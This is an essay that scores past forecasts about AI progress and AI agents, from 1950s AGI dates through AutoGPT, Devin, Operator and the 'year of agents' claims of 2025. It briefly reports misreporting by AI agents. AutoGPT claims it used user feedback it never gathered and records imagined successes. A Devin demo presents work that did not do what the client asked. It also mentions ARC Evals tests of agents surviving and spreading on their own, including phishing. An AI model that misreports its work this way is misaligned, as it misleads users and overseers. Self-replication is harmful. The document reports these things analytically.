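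According to an old joke, AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years away. Such a date is near enough to make researchers' work seem important, but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts favour such dates. They found no support for a rival theory, the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

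The database included 15 predictions that had already failed, and their dates clustered about as many years ahead as those of the other predictions. This is a good reason to give such dates little weight, but it does not show that they are wrong. Someone who always says "in 20 years" will be right 20 years before the event, even after decades of being wrong. Legg's date of 2028 was 17 years away when he gave it, well inside the cluster, and it may yet prove correct.

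Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's appeal to experts. Several people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

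Armstrong then compared four groups. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead, against 8% of those from AGI researchers. The groups are small, but AGI researchers expected AGI soonest, which could be because they knew more or because optimists choose to work on it.

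### The tasks that researchers dated in 2016

Grace and colleagues' survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, which are easier to grade than AGI. Some require a long sequence of actions. The dates in the table are the median forecasts, counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Median date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best humans | Mid-2019 | No public success by February 2023 | Premature |
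| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat elite professionals in six-player games in 2019 | Met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | No public success by February 2023 | Premature |
| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time | Mid-2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not show that it could do this | Premature |
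| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators | Mid-2024 | Banks still relied on human operators | Premature |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 | Overtaken if the 57 standard games count |

The researchers were estimating when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly, so the verdicts here rest on public results and allow an extra year after the forecast date. The verdict on Angry Birds could be unfair, because no leading laboratory seems to have thought the game worth much effort. Telephone banking is a better test because companies stood to save a lot of money by automating it. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 call-centre jobs after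 introducing a voice bot, but it reversed the decision in August and apologised.

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones as of February 2023. He judged that 10 had happened and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every predicted date had been 1.5 times as far away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. Such a forecaster would have needed to know that share in advance, but nothing else about AI. The forecasts' score also depends on close judgment calls. It was 0.19 before Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, according to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, another version of his post.

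The results for individual milestones are more informative about agents than the total. Levermore counted seven milestones as having a 50% chance. Three happened: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists of numbers and answering factual questions. The four that didn't were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry, all of which require the system to act. Six milestones that he counted as having a 10% chance did happen, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. He rounded probabilities down, so the researchers had thought these likelier than 10% suggests. Even so, they overestimated systems that act and underestimated systems that produce text, and the two errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

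Their biggest misses were in mathematics, where their median dates were decades away. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

The researchers' median forecast was about 2059 for AI routinely proving publishable theorems without help, including coming up with the theorems itself. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. OpenAI had supplied the problems, so on a strict reading the milestone has not been met. If AI doesn't have to come up with the theorems, the median forecast was more than 30 years too late.

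### OpenAI's Universe

None of the 32 milestones covered ordinary computer work, such as filling in forms on a website, but OpenAI attempted it the same year. In December 2016 it released Universe, which let a program use games, websites and other applications as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Universe had more than 1,000 environments to practise in, and OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could quickly master unfamiliar ones.

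OpenAI gave no date for this, so there is no forecast to score. The agents learned largely by trial and error, and because random clicking rarely completes a web form, they had few successes to learn from. OpenAI later abandoned Universe and referred its users to Gym Retro, a 2018 collection of video games with no websites. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on the web tasks, has since said that the attempt came much too early. OpenAI released Operator, its first public agent that could use websites, in January 2025, eight years after Universe.

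### Whether tasks were easier to date than AGI

Every AGI forecast in the table with a firm deadline that has passed was premature, apart from Goertzel's, which was conditional. This was inevitable, because the forecasts all concern roughly the same event, and until it occurs, every deadline that passes is another failure. Simon and Vinge were certainly too early, but we can't infer from their record whether Legg is too.

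Task forecasts are more informative than AGI forecasts because each concerns a different event and can be wrong in either direction. The 2016 task forecasts did better overall than the expired AGI dates, since about as many milestones were reached as the researchers expected. They were much less useful for predicting agents. Laundry, telephone banking and most of the games came later than the median date, if they came at all. The same was true of most of the agents promised in the 1990s. The milestones reached earlier than forecast were mainly in exams, conversation and mathematics, where a system can succeed by producing the right text.

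## Scoring the predictions of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within three weeks, two people outside the big AI companies had each published code that ran it in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, posted AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted BabyAGI a few days later. By 21 April, AutoGPT had over 100,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that this was more than the programming language Go had, and added that it was unclear how useful such agents were for real tasks.

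### How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked

Both programs had the model write its own to-do list. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay from that April in a newsletter for AI engineers, describes the parts of BabyAGI, whose first version had fewer than 150 lines of code. It repeated four steps until the user stopped it:

1. Take the first task on the list and look up notes from earlier tasks that seem relevant.
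2. Send the task and the notes to the model, and store the answer in a database.
3. Ask the model for new tasks in the light of that answer.
4. Ask the model to put the list in order of priority, and start again.

Nakajima's original only wrote text about each task, and other developers added the ability to act on the internet. AutoGPT was much bigger and could search the web, edit files and run code. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command. The user typed "y" to approve each command, or approved a hundred in advance.

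Tom's Hardware tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI in April 2023 and found no practical job that either did well. AutoGPT spent about 45 minutes building a three-page website for an invented company. Its instructions specified that the company collected no user data, but it wrote a privacy policy listing several types that the company might collect. While writing a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT displayed a plan to test the draft on a group of users, and ten seconds later it displayed a message that it had used their feedback. When assigned five tutorials to write, BabyAGI kept rewriting the list and starting again at number one.

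Such loops had several causes. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, so a long record soon stopped fitting. The database retrieved notes that resembled the current task, but these did not necessarily show that the task was already done. Nothing outside the model checked its work, so the agent recorded imagined successes as real. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) also blamed the short list of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts. He estimated that a small task cost $14.40, assuming 50 steps that each filled the context window and cost 28.8 cents. The user paid again for the next task, even if it was nearly the same.

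### What people predicted

Much of the enthusiasm came without dates. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", though he also warned that models do not know their own limitations. Latent Space declared, "The fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents." It compared agents in 2023 with self-driving cars in about 2015, and expected people to hand over control gradually during the next decade and one person to supervise many AIs only in the decade after that. By the third quarter, *Towards the AI Agent Ecosystem* (2023), published by the start-up investor Activant Capital, described teams of agents completing complex work autonomously as "possible today".

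Founders' predictions were a little more cautious. In July Reuters interviewed about two dozen entrepreneurs, investors and experts for an article that Carrier Management (2023) republished. Kanjun Qiu, head of the start-up Generally Intelligent, and four other agent developers expected the first systems that could "reliably perform multi-step tasks with some autonomy" to reach the market within a year, in narrow areas such as coding and marketing. Div Garg said his agent, which could order a burger online, "could evolve into Jarvis", the butler-like AI in the *Iron Man* films.

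The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and by then head of Inflection AI, proposed a test of machine ability in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI would get $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, though people could still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign contracts. Suleyman wrote that "something like this could be as little as two years away".

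Bill Gates gave the best-known date on 9 November. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he complained that people had to choose a different app for each task and predicted that "in the next five years, this will change completely." People would tell a device what they wanted, and "anyone who's online will be able to have a personal assistant" far beyond the technology of 2023. VentureBeat pointed out that Gates had already invested in personal AI, which the post did not mention.

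News coverage altered both dates. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported Suleyman's "could be as little as two years" as a prediction that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. Fortune (2023) quoted Gates's five years correctly but opened its story with "less than a decade". Scoring the predictions from this coverage would be too harsh on Suleyman and too lenient on Gates.

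Sceptics disagreed about what was wrong. Xiao thought AutoGPT far from practical but agents a promising direction. Aravind Srinivas, head of Perplexity, told Reuters that an AI needed constant supervision, like a baby, and chose to sell a supervised assistant instead. (Two years later Perplexity released Comet, the browser with a built-in agent.)

Other sceptics thought the whole approach would fail. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in spring 2023 that a model which writes one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each token, so long answers almost surely fail. This is the *p*ⁿ formula for multi-step tasks, applied to tokens. He predicted that in five years nobody in their right mind would use such models. GDELT Project's *The Perils Of AI-Powered Autonomous Agents In The Real World* went further, describing agents as autocompletion engines that could only copy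 and paste what others had done before.

### What tests showed in 2023

Four sets of results came out between July and November, and they were the best evidence available at the time.

| Test | Task | Best AI result in 2023 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, July | 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum and other sites | 14.4% | 78.2% |
| ARC Evals study, August | 12 tasks relevant to an agent surviving and spreading on its own | Only the easiest tasks | – |
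| SWE-bench, October | 2,294 real problems in Python software | 2.0% | Developers had fixed all of them |
| GAIA, November | 466 questions that need browsing, files or other tools | 15% | 92% |

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on ordinary errands, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. It suggested that GPT-4 agents failed because they didn't explore actively or recover from mistakes. METR later found the same weakness when it read GPT-4's failed runs.

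*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) used questions meant to be easy for people, who needed between 6 and 17 minutes for each. The questions did not require risky actions such as making a booking or posting online, so agents mostly had to look things up. GPT-4 with plugins still answered no more than 30% of the easiest questions and none of the hardest. This is consistent with METR's later estimate that GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of three and a half minutes.

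One of GAIA's authors worked at AutoGPT, and AutoGPT did badly on the benchmark. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores of 4% for GPT-4 alone, 5% for AutoGPT, and 14.6% for GPT-4 when a person chose the plugins for each question. The AutoGPT loop that had excited so many people added one percentage point, far less than the gain from having a person choose the tools.

The SWE-bench result was even worse, but it is weak evidence about coding agents because Claude 2 had to answer in one attempt, without running the code and trying again. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, built four simple agents on GPT-4 and Claude and gave them tasks ranging from finding a password in a file system to targeted phishing. It warned that the agents' failures could not rule out success by agents in the near future.

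That was a sensible warning. By 2024 an agent had scored 53% on WebArena, according to a comparison in *WebOperator* (2025). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 64.8% on GAIA's public questions.

### The products of 2024

In January 2024 the start-up Rabbit presented the r1, a $199 handheld device with a "large action model" that was meant to operate apps for its owner. At the launch, Rabbit's founder used it to order a pizza and plan a trip to London. When the r1 shipped in late April, the only outside services it connected to were Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney, and reviewers found that even those often failed. Rabbit did not offer an agent for websites in general until October.

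The r1 was based on the same idea as Gates's, that people would say what they wanted instead of opening apps. But people could already order a taxi on their phones in a few taps, which was better than using an agent that succeeded only most of the time.

The evidence for Devin was stronger. Cognition, another start-up, introduced it in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer" and reported that it had solved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, seven times the previous record. The score was credible because within weeks a Princeton team released an open-source agent that solved about 12%. Unlike AutoGPT, these agents could run the code and read the error messages, so they had some information about their mistakes that didn't come from the model.

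The demonstrations were less solid. Cognition released a video of Devin doing a paid freelance job, but the programmer Carl Brown reviewed it and found that Devin had not done what the client asked for, and that some of the errors it fixed were in files it had created itself. In January 2025, after Devin had gone on general sale, three researchers at the company Answer.AI reported that it had succeeded at three of the 20 tasks they gave it and failed at 14, with three inconclusive.

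Three out of 20 is 15%, very close to Cognition's own benchmark figure. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Devin had changed in the meantime. Still, anyone who relied on the figure in the launch announcement and ignored the description of Devin as a software engineer would have had about the right expectations.

### The verdicts

None of these forecasters gave a probability, so there are no Brier scores to calculate.

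| Prediction | Deadline | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy: AutoGPTs are the "next frontier" | None | Unscorable | Met |
| Latent Space: agents are a killer app already | April 2023 | Premature | Premature |
| Latent Space: one person supervises many AIs | About 2033 to 2043 | Open | Overtaken, for programmers |
| Activant Capital: autonomous complex work is possible now | Autumn 2023 | Premature | Premature |
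| Qiu and four others: reliable agents for narrow tasks on the market | July 2024 | Premature | Met only if fixed workflows count |
| Garg: the agent "could" become Jarvis | None | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| Suleyman: an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | July 2025 | Unscorable | Premature |
| Gates: agents replace the choice of apps | November 2028 | Open, leaning premature | Open, leaning met |
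| LeCun: nobody sensible uses models that write token by token | Spring 2028 | Open, leaning premature | Open, leaning premature |
| GDELT Project: agents can only copy | None | Overtaken | Correct about early agents |

Karpathy's phrase can hardly be wrong, but he had noticed something important. Nearly every agent on the market now runs a model in a loop with tools. Fortune (March 2026) described his own version, an agent that keeps changing a piece of code to improve it, which he expected to grow into a swarm. But Willison quotes him in February 2026 as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

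If he was right, Qiu and the others were about 17 months early. Their forecast failed because it included the word "reliably". In June 2024, a month before their deadline, the customer-service company Sierra released τ-bench, and the best agents completed fewer than half of its tasks. They succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Without "reliably", the forecast would have been met, but AutoGPT would arguably have met it before they made it.

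Because Suleyman said "could", his forecast was not wrong on a strict reading. If "could" is read as "will", the forecast was premature by a wide margin. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude handed out discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and lost money. Suleyman never said whether the $1 million was revenue or profit, but no AI came close enough for the difference to matter.

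Gates's prediction still has 23 months to run. Read loosely, "You won't have to use different apps" requires only that agents can do the work, even if people keep opening apps out of habit. On that reading he will probably be right, since agents can already book trips and buy things, and OpenAI and others sell them to the public. On a strict reading, agents must have "completely" changed how ordinary people use computers, and the evidence leans against that. Few people with personal OpenAI accounts use Codex, and United Airlines does not let agents book its flights.

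Even enthusiasts have trouble trusting agents. The assistant Gates described needs access to its user's messages and knowledge of their movements and relationships. In February 2026 Karpathy bought a computer to try out "Claws", agents that run persistently and keep their own schedule, but he was wary of running OpenClaw, one of the best-known.

The sceptics who rejected the whole approach did worse than those who only found AutoGPT useless. Agents still mostly run on models that write token by token, but they have become much better at noticing and repairing their errors, a possibility LeCun's formula leaves out. The GDELT Project's claim fairly described many early agents, but as a claim about what such systems could ever do, it is hard to reconcile with the new mathematical proofs of 2026.

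### Whether a careful reader could have seen the gap

The warnings were easy to find, and many came from people with money in the field. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) reported in April that Nathan Benaich, an investor who also publishes the State of AI Report, said it remained to be seen how robust agents were on unusual tasks. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written for Sequoia Capital, Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked" and said that agents planned better than they acted. In the Reuters article that carried Qiu's forecast, eight developers described the agents of the day as proofs of concept that often froze. Readers could also try AutoGPT for a few dollars.

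The *p*ⁿ formula supported the same conclusion. With a 95% chance of success at each step, an agent would finish one of Xiao's 50-step tasks about 8% of the time, which is enough for a good demonstration because that needs only one lucky run. To finish 90% of them, it would have to cut its error rate per step by a factor of more than 20.

Predicting how long the improvement would take was much harder. METR did not publish its trend in time horizons until 2025, and in 2023 the obvious comparison was with self-driving cars. Latent Space judged that agents were where those cars had been in 2015. Eight years later, in 2023, about 200 driverless cars were on the streets of San Francisco. The same interval would have put useful agents in 2031, which was roughly five years too late for programming but may yet be about right for trips and shopping.

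## Scoring the claim that 2025 would be the year of agents

By the end of 2024, much better models were running the loop that AutoGPT had made famous, and several companies were preparing to sell agents. In January 2025 their executives promised that agents would soon be doing people's work. Headline writers shortened this to "the year of agents", which is too vague to score. The original statements are easier to score because some included a date, a product or a number.

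### The claims of January 2025

The best-known statement of the claim comes from *Reflections*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2025). He wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". In the sentence before, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which may be why so many people remember the sentence about agents as a promise.

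Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in a keynote speech at a trade show on 6 January that "the age of AI Agentics is here" (Seipel, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*). He also expected every company's IT department to become "the HR department of AI agents in the future" (Fortune, 2025). Neither statement can be scored, because the first has no test and the second has no date.

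Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more specific at Davos on 21 January. He predicted that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you" that year, such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and said there was "no question" about it (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). The headline's slogan was Axios's wording. OpenAI released Operator two days after he spoke, so Weil was largely describing a product he was about to launch.

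### Operator, ChatGPT agent and the coding agents

OpenAI released Operator as a "research preview" for US subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator ran a web browser on OpenAI's servers, looked at images of each page, and clicked and typed as a person would. It returned control to the user for passwords and payments. Axios (2025) wrote that the launch showed only "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries". Operator scored 38% on OSWorld, about half of what people score.

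In July OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool in a new product, ChatGPT agent, and closed the separate Operator site at the end of August. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that in one case the new agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Weil's prediction was met if it meant only that ChatGPT could do things on the web, but premature if it meant that people could leave forms and bookings to it unsupervised. Agents improved quickly in tests, with the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 nearly twice Operator's, but the products of 2025 were still not dependable.

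Coding agents did much better. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 and made it generally available in May, the same month OpenAI launched its Codex agent. By November, Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told Axios that coding has "the perfect workflow" for agents, while other knowledge work is "10 times messier". Code is mostly text, divides into modules and gives quick feedback. Businesses were more reluctant to hand other work to models that still made mistakes.

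Many programmers noticed a sudden improvement in coding agents around the turn of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents hadn't worked before December "and basically work since". He credited the models' higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. John D. Cook's *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* gives one practitioner's rough estimate that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% after the winter's improvements.

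METR's measurements show no matching leap. The 50% time horizon grew by about half between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, slightly slower than the trend. Steady progress can still feel sudden to a user. Suppose a programmer can do a task by hand in an hour, or spend 20 minutes checking an agent's attempt and then do the task by hand if the attempt was bad. With a 30% success rate, using the agent takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than working by hand. At 60% it takes 44 minutes, so the programmer starts using the agent for all such tasks.

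### Altman's sentence on a strict and a lenient reading

On the strict reading, agents had to change output measurably at many companies by 31 December 2025. Chatbots and pilot projects don't count. The evidence is against this having happened. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was about the same in mid-2025 and mid-2026, and METR's late-2025 experiment could not rule out that AI saved developers no time. The forecast was premature if its "may" is read as "will".

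The lenient reading requires only that agents materially changed what some companies produced, and the best evidence for this comes from Meta. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. Most of the increase came from agentic coding, with a big jump in the fourth quarter. If "most" means more than half, agents added at least 15% to the average engineer's output.

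Li did not explain how Meta measures output, and Meta spends so heavily on AI that it has an incentive to tell investors the technology works. She added that the heaviest users of AI coding tools had increased their output by 80% in a year, but those engineers may have been improving faster than their colleagues anyway. Even if the true effect was half as large, it would be material for a company with tens of thousands of employees. If the forecast's "may" is replaced with "will", the forecast was met on this reading.

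Altman's sentence can't be scored as written because it says "may". If "may" means 30%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 on the strict reading, where the event did not happen, and 0.49 on the lenient one, where it did. If "may" means 70%, the scores are reversed. Because Altman specified neither a probability nor a reading, anyone can make him look good or bad by choosing them.

Altman seems to have privately expected more than the word "may" in his forecast suggests. Small reports in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* that Altman later told a conference in Sydney he had expected far more jobs to disappear by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". But that remark was about employment, and agents can change a company's output without removing any jobs. Meta's workforce grew by 6% in 2025.

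### AI engineers and the share of code

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could effectively be a mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025). On 29 January, he told investors in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) that 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" such an agent. He did not expect it to be "extremely widely deployed" that year, and thought the more dramatic change would come in 2026 and beyond.

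The forecast to investors is one of the best in the batch because it gives separate dates for capability and deployment. The deployment part was met. The capability part was met weeks before the deadline if a mid-level engineer is defined by the coding tasks one can complete in a few hours. It was premature if the agent must also learn a company's systems over months, as a human engineer would. The version on Rogan's podcast is harder to count as met because it included Meta. In January 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had spent 2025 rebuilding the foundations of its AI programme and that the new models were still to come.

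In April 2025 Zuckerberg predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its Llama models within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code within 12* (2025) accused him of moving the goalposts, but this forecast is compatible with his earlier one, that AI would have an engineer's abilities, because an AI can have those abilities long before it writes most of a team's code. heise online's *Meta-CEO Zuckerberg* applied the forecast to all of Meta's code, which makes it harder to meet. The forecast for Llama was probably met by the later deadline, October 2026, since AI was by then writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

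Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most famous numerical forecast. On 10 March 2025, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

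Later accounts changed the terms of Amodei's forecast. Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months, which would add three months, and the figure as "up to 90%", which almost any percentage would satisfy. At a conference in October 2025, Amodei himself recalled it as a six-month forecast, as quoted in CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025*.

He never said whose code he meant. If he meant the whole industry's, the forecast was premature. In spring 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI wrote 30% of the company's code, according to heise online. For the industry to reach 90% by September, that share would have had to triple within months, even at companies much slower than Microsoft to adopt AI.

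*Fortune* judged the 90% forecast largely true of Anthropic. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. He had not written any himself for more than two months, and had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day and 27 the day before, Fortune (2026) reported in a separate article. So if Amodei meant Anthropic, the twelve-month forecast was met early, and the six-month one was probably either met or missed by a few months at most. Cherny sells the product he was praising, but other programmers were reporting similar changes by then.

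AI can write a high share of code without greatly increasing output. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day. If an agent adds 900 lines, AI writes 90% of the code and total output is ten times as high. If the agent instead writes 90 of the original 100 lines, its share is also 90%, but total output does not change. Amodei acknowledged at the time that people would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

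IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed with Amodei that same week. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AI could write 20% to 30% of code. Krishna gave no date, so his forecast can be scored only if it is read as an estimate for the industry in September 2025 or as a limit on what AI could do. The estimate was probably closer than Amodei's 90%, but the limit was too low for Anthropic within a year.

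Amodei also made a larger forecast that evening, one of the few from an executive that comes with a probability. He was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. The four-year deadline is March 2029, so the forecast is still open. Scored at 75%, it will have a Brier score of 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

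### A billion agents and virtual employees

A Salesforce page for its September 2024 conference quotes Marc Benioff, who runs the company, on his vision "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and Agentforce is its product for building agents. TechInformed also reported an aim of having a billion users interact with AI agents by the following year's conference.

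In December 2025 Salesforce announced that it had closed about 18,500 Agentforce deals. Reaching a billion agents would have required about 54,000 per deal. The forecast was premature. "Empower" is vague, but it is hard to think of a way of counting that would close that gap. The aim of a billion users was not much closer to being met. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of the October 2025 conference, and most of them used it as a chatbot.

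At Davos, Benioff made the safer claim that today's chief executives would be the last to "manage a workforce of only human beings" (Axios, *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value*, 2025). Some chief executives stay in the job for twenty years, so the claim has no usable deadline.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, made a more precise forecast in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025), published on 22 April. He expected virtual employees to begin operating on corporate networks within a year. They would be far more autonomous than the agents of the time, and each would have its own memories, role in the company, account and password. His main concern was security. He asked who would be responsible if an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks hacked the system in which its employer tests new code.

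Wilkins (2026), in *Tall Tales*, returned to the forecast on the day it expired. On a generous reading, which requires only that virtual employees with logins had begun to appear, it came true within about ten weeks. By the end of June 2025 the bank BNY had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. They did narrow jobs such as checking payment instructions, so they lacked the autonomy that Clinton had described, and the forecast was premature if virtual employees must meet his whole description.

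### Deloitte's and Gartner's numbers

In November 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) would launch pilots or proofs of concept with agents in 2025, rising to 50% in 2027.

The 2025 forecast was met. In McKinsey's survey that summer, 70% of large organisations were at least experimenting with agents. At smaller organisations, 22% were already scaling them, so the share that had at least piloted them was almost certainly above a quarter. Large companies passed the 2027 figure two years early. The 2027 forecast remains open for companies in general, because a survey of executives is a poor guide to small firms.

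Gartner's forecasts run later:

- By the end of 2026, 40% of business applications will include agents built for a specific task, up from less than 5% in 2025. This has less than four weeks left.
- By the end of 2027, companies will cancel over 40% of their projects with agents because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks.
- By 2028, 33% of business applications will include "agentic AI", up from less than 1% in 2024.
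- By 2028, agents will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by themselves, up from none in 2024.

Gartner's two forecasts about applications are hard to reconcile. In June 2025 it repeated its forecast of 33% by 2028, and in August it predicted 40% by the end of 2026. If both use "agent" in the same sense, the later forecast implies that applications will pass 33% more than a year early. Gartner may have meant something more autonomous by "agentic AI", but then a grader needs to know what distinguishes it from other agents. The count could also be generous, since a software company can add one small agent to a large program and advertise the whole program as having agents.

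The forecast about cancellations is the most useful one for anyone who expects smooth adoption, but it needs a baseline. Companies cancel many new software projects of every kind, so 40% might be a normal rate. A grader would also have to decide whether a pilot that ends on schedule counts as cancelled. The forecast about 15% of decisions can't be scored, because nobody counts the decisions made at work.

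### What the sceptics got right

The strongest argument against calling 2025 the year of agents is that, by the end of the year, no product did for other office work what Claude Code did for programming. Newport points out that the industry had reason to expect the success in programming to spread, since a system that can work through a complicated program ought to be able to fill in a web form. Newport concludes that the predictions failed and that nobody knows how to build the digital employees people had been told to expect.

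The slogan's later use supports him. OODA Loop excerpted a January 2026 report from Davos that contained the line "this will actually be the year of agentic AI". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told Axios that within a year assistants would be "getting things done for us across the web and the real world". Weil had said almost the same about 2025. A correct forecast will prove very little if executives name each new year as the year of agents, because one of them will eventually be right.

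But Newport goes too far in writing that "none of that ended up happening". He places the rise of Claude Code and Codex in "previous years", but both agents came out in 2025, so his account of that year omits its main success. His claim about office work was correct when he made it in early January 2026, but it soon needed revising. Later that month, Anthropic released Cowork, which applied Claude Code's methods to documents, spreadsheets and other office files.

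Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, told Newport that the models behind these agents would never deliver what the companies had promised. He described the agents as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". A prediction that something will never happen can be disproved but not confirmed, and it is unclear which promises Marcus meant. His prediction has already failed if they include agents that do much of a programmer's work, but it remains open if he meant only an all-purpose digital employee.

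Marcus made a better forecast on 1 January 2025. He predicted that companies would hype agents all year, but that agents would be far from reliable except possibly in very narrow uses. The forecast came true. Programming is arguably not a very narrow use, but even coding agents were not reliable for most of 2025, if Karpathy's account is right.

Karpathy was the most influential sceptic because he had helped to found OpenAI and used coding agents himself. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why this would be the decade of agents rather than the year. Karpathy answered that agents lacked intelligence, could not use computers properly and had other cognitive deficits. "They just don't work," he said, and he expected the problems to take about a decade to solve (Fortune, 2025). He also accused the industry of pretending that its agents were amazing when the result was "slop"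 (Fortune, 2025).

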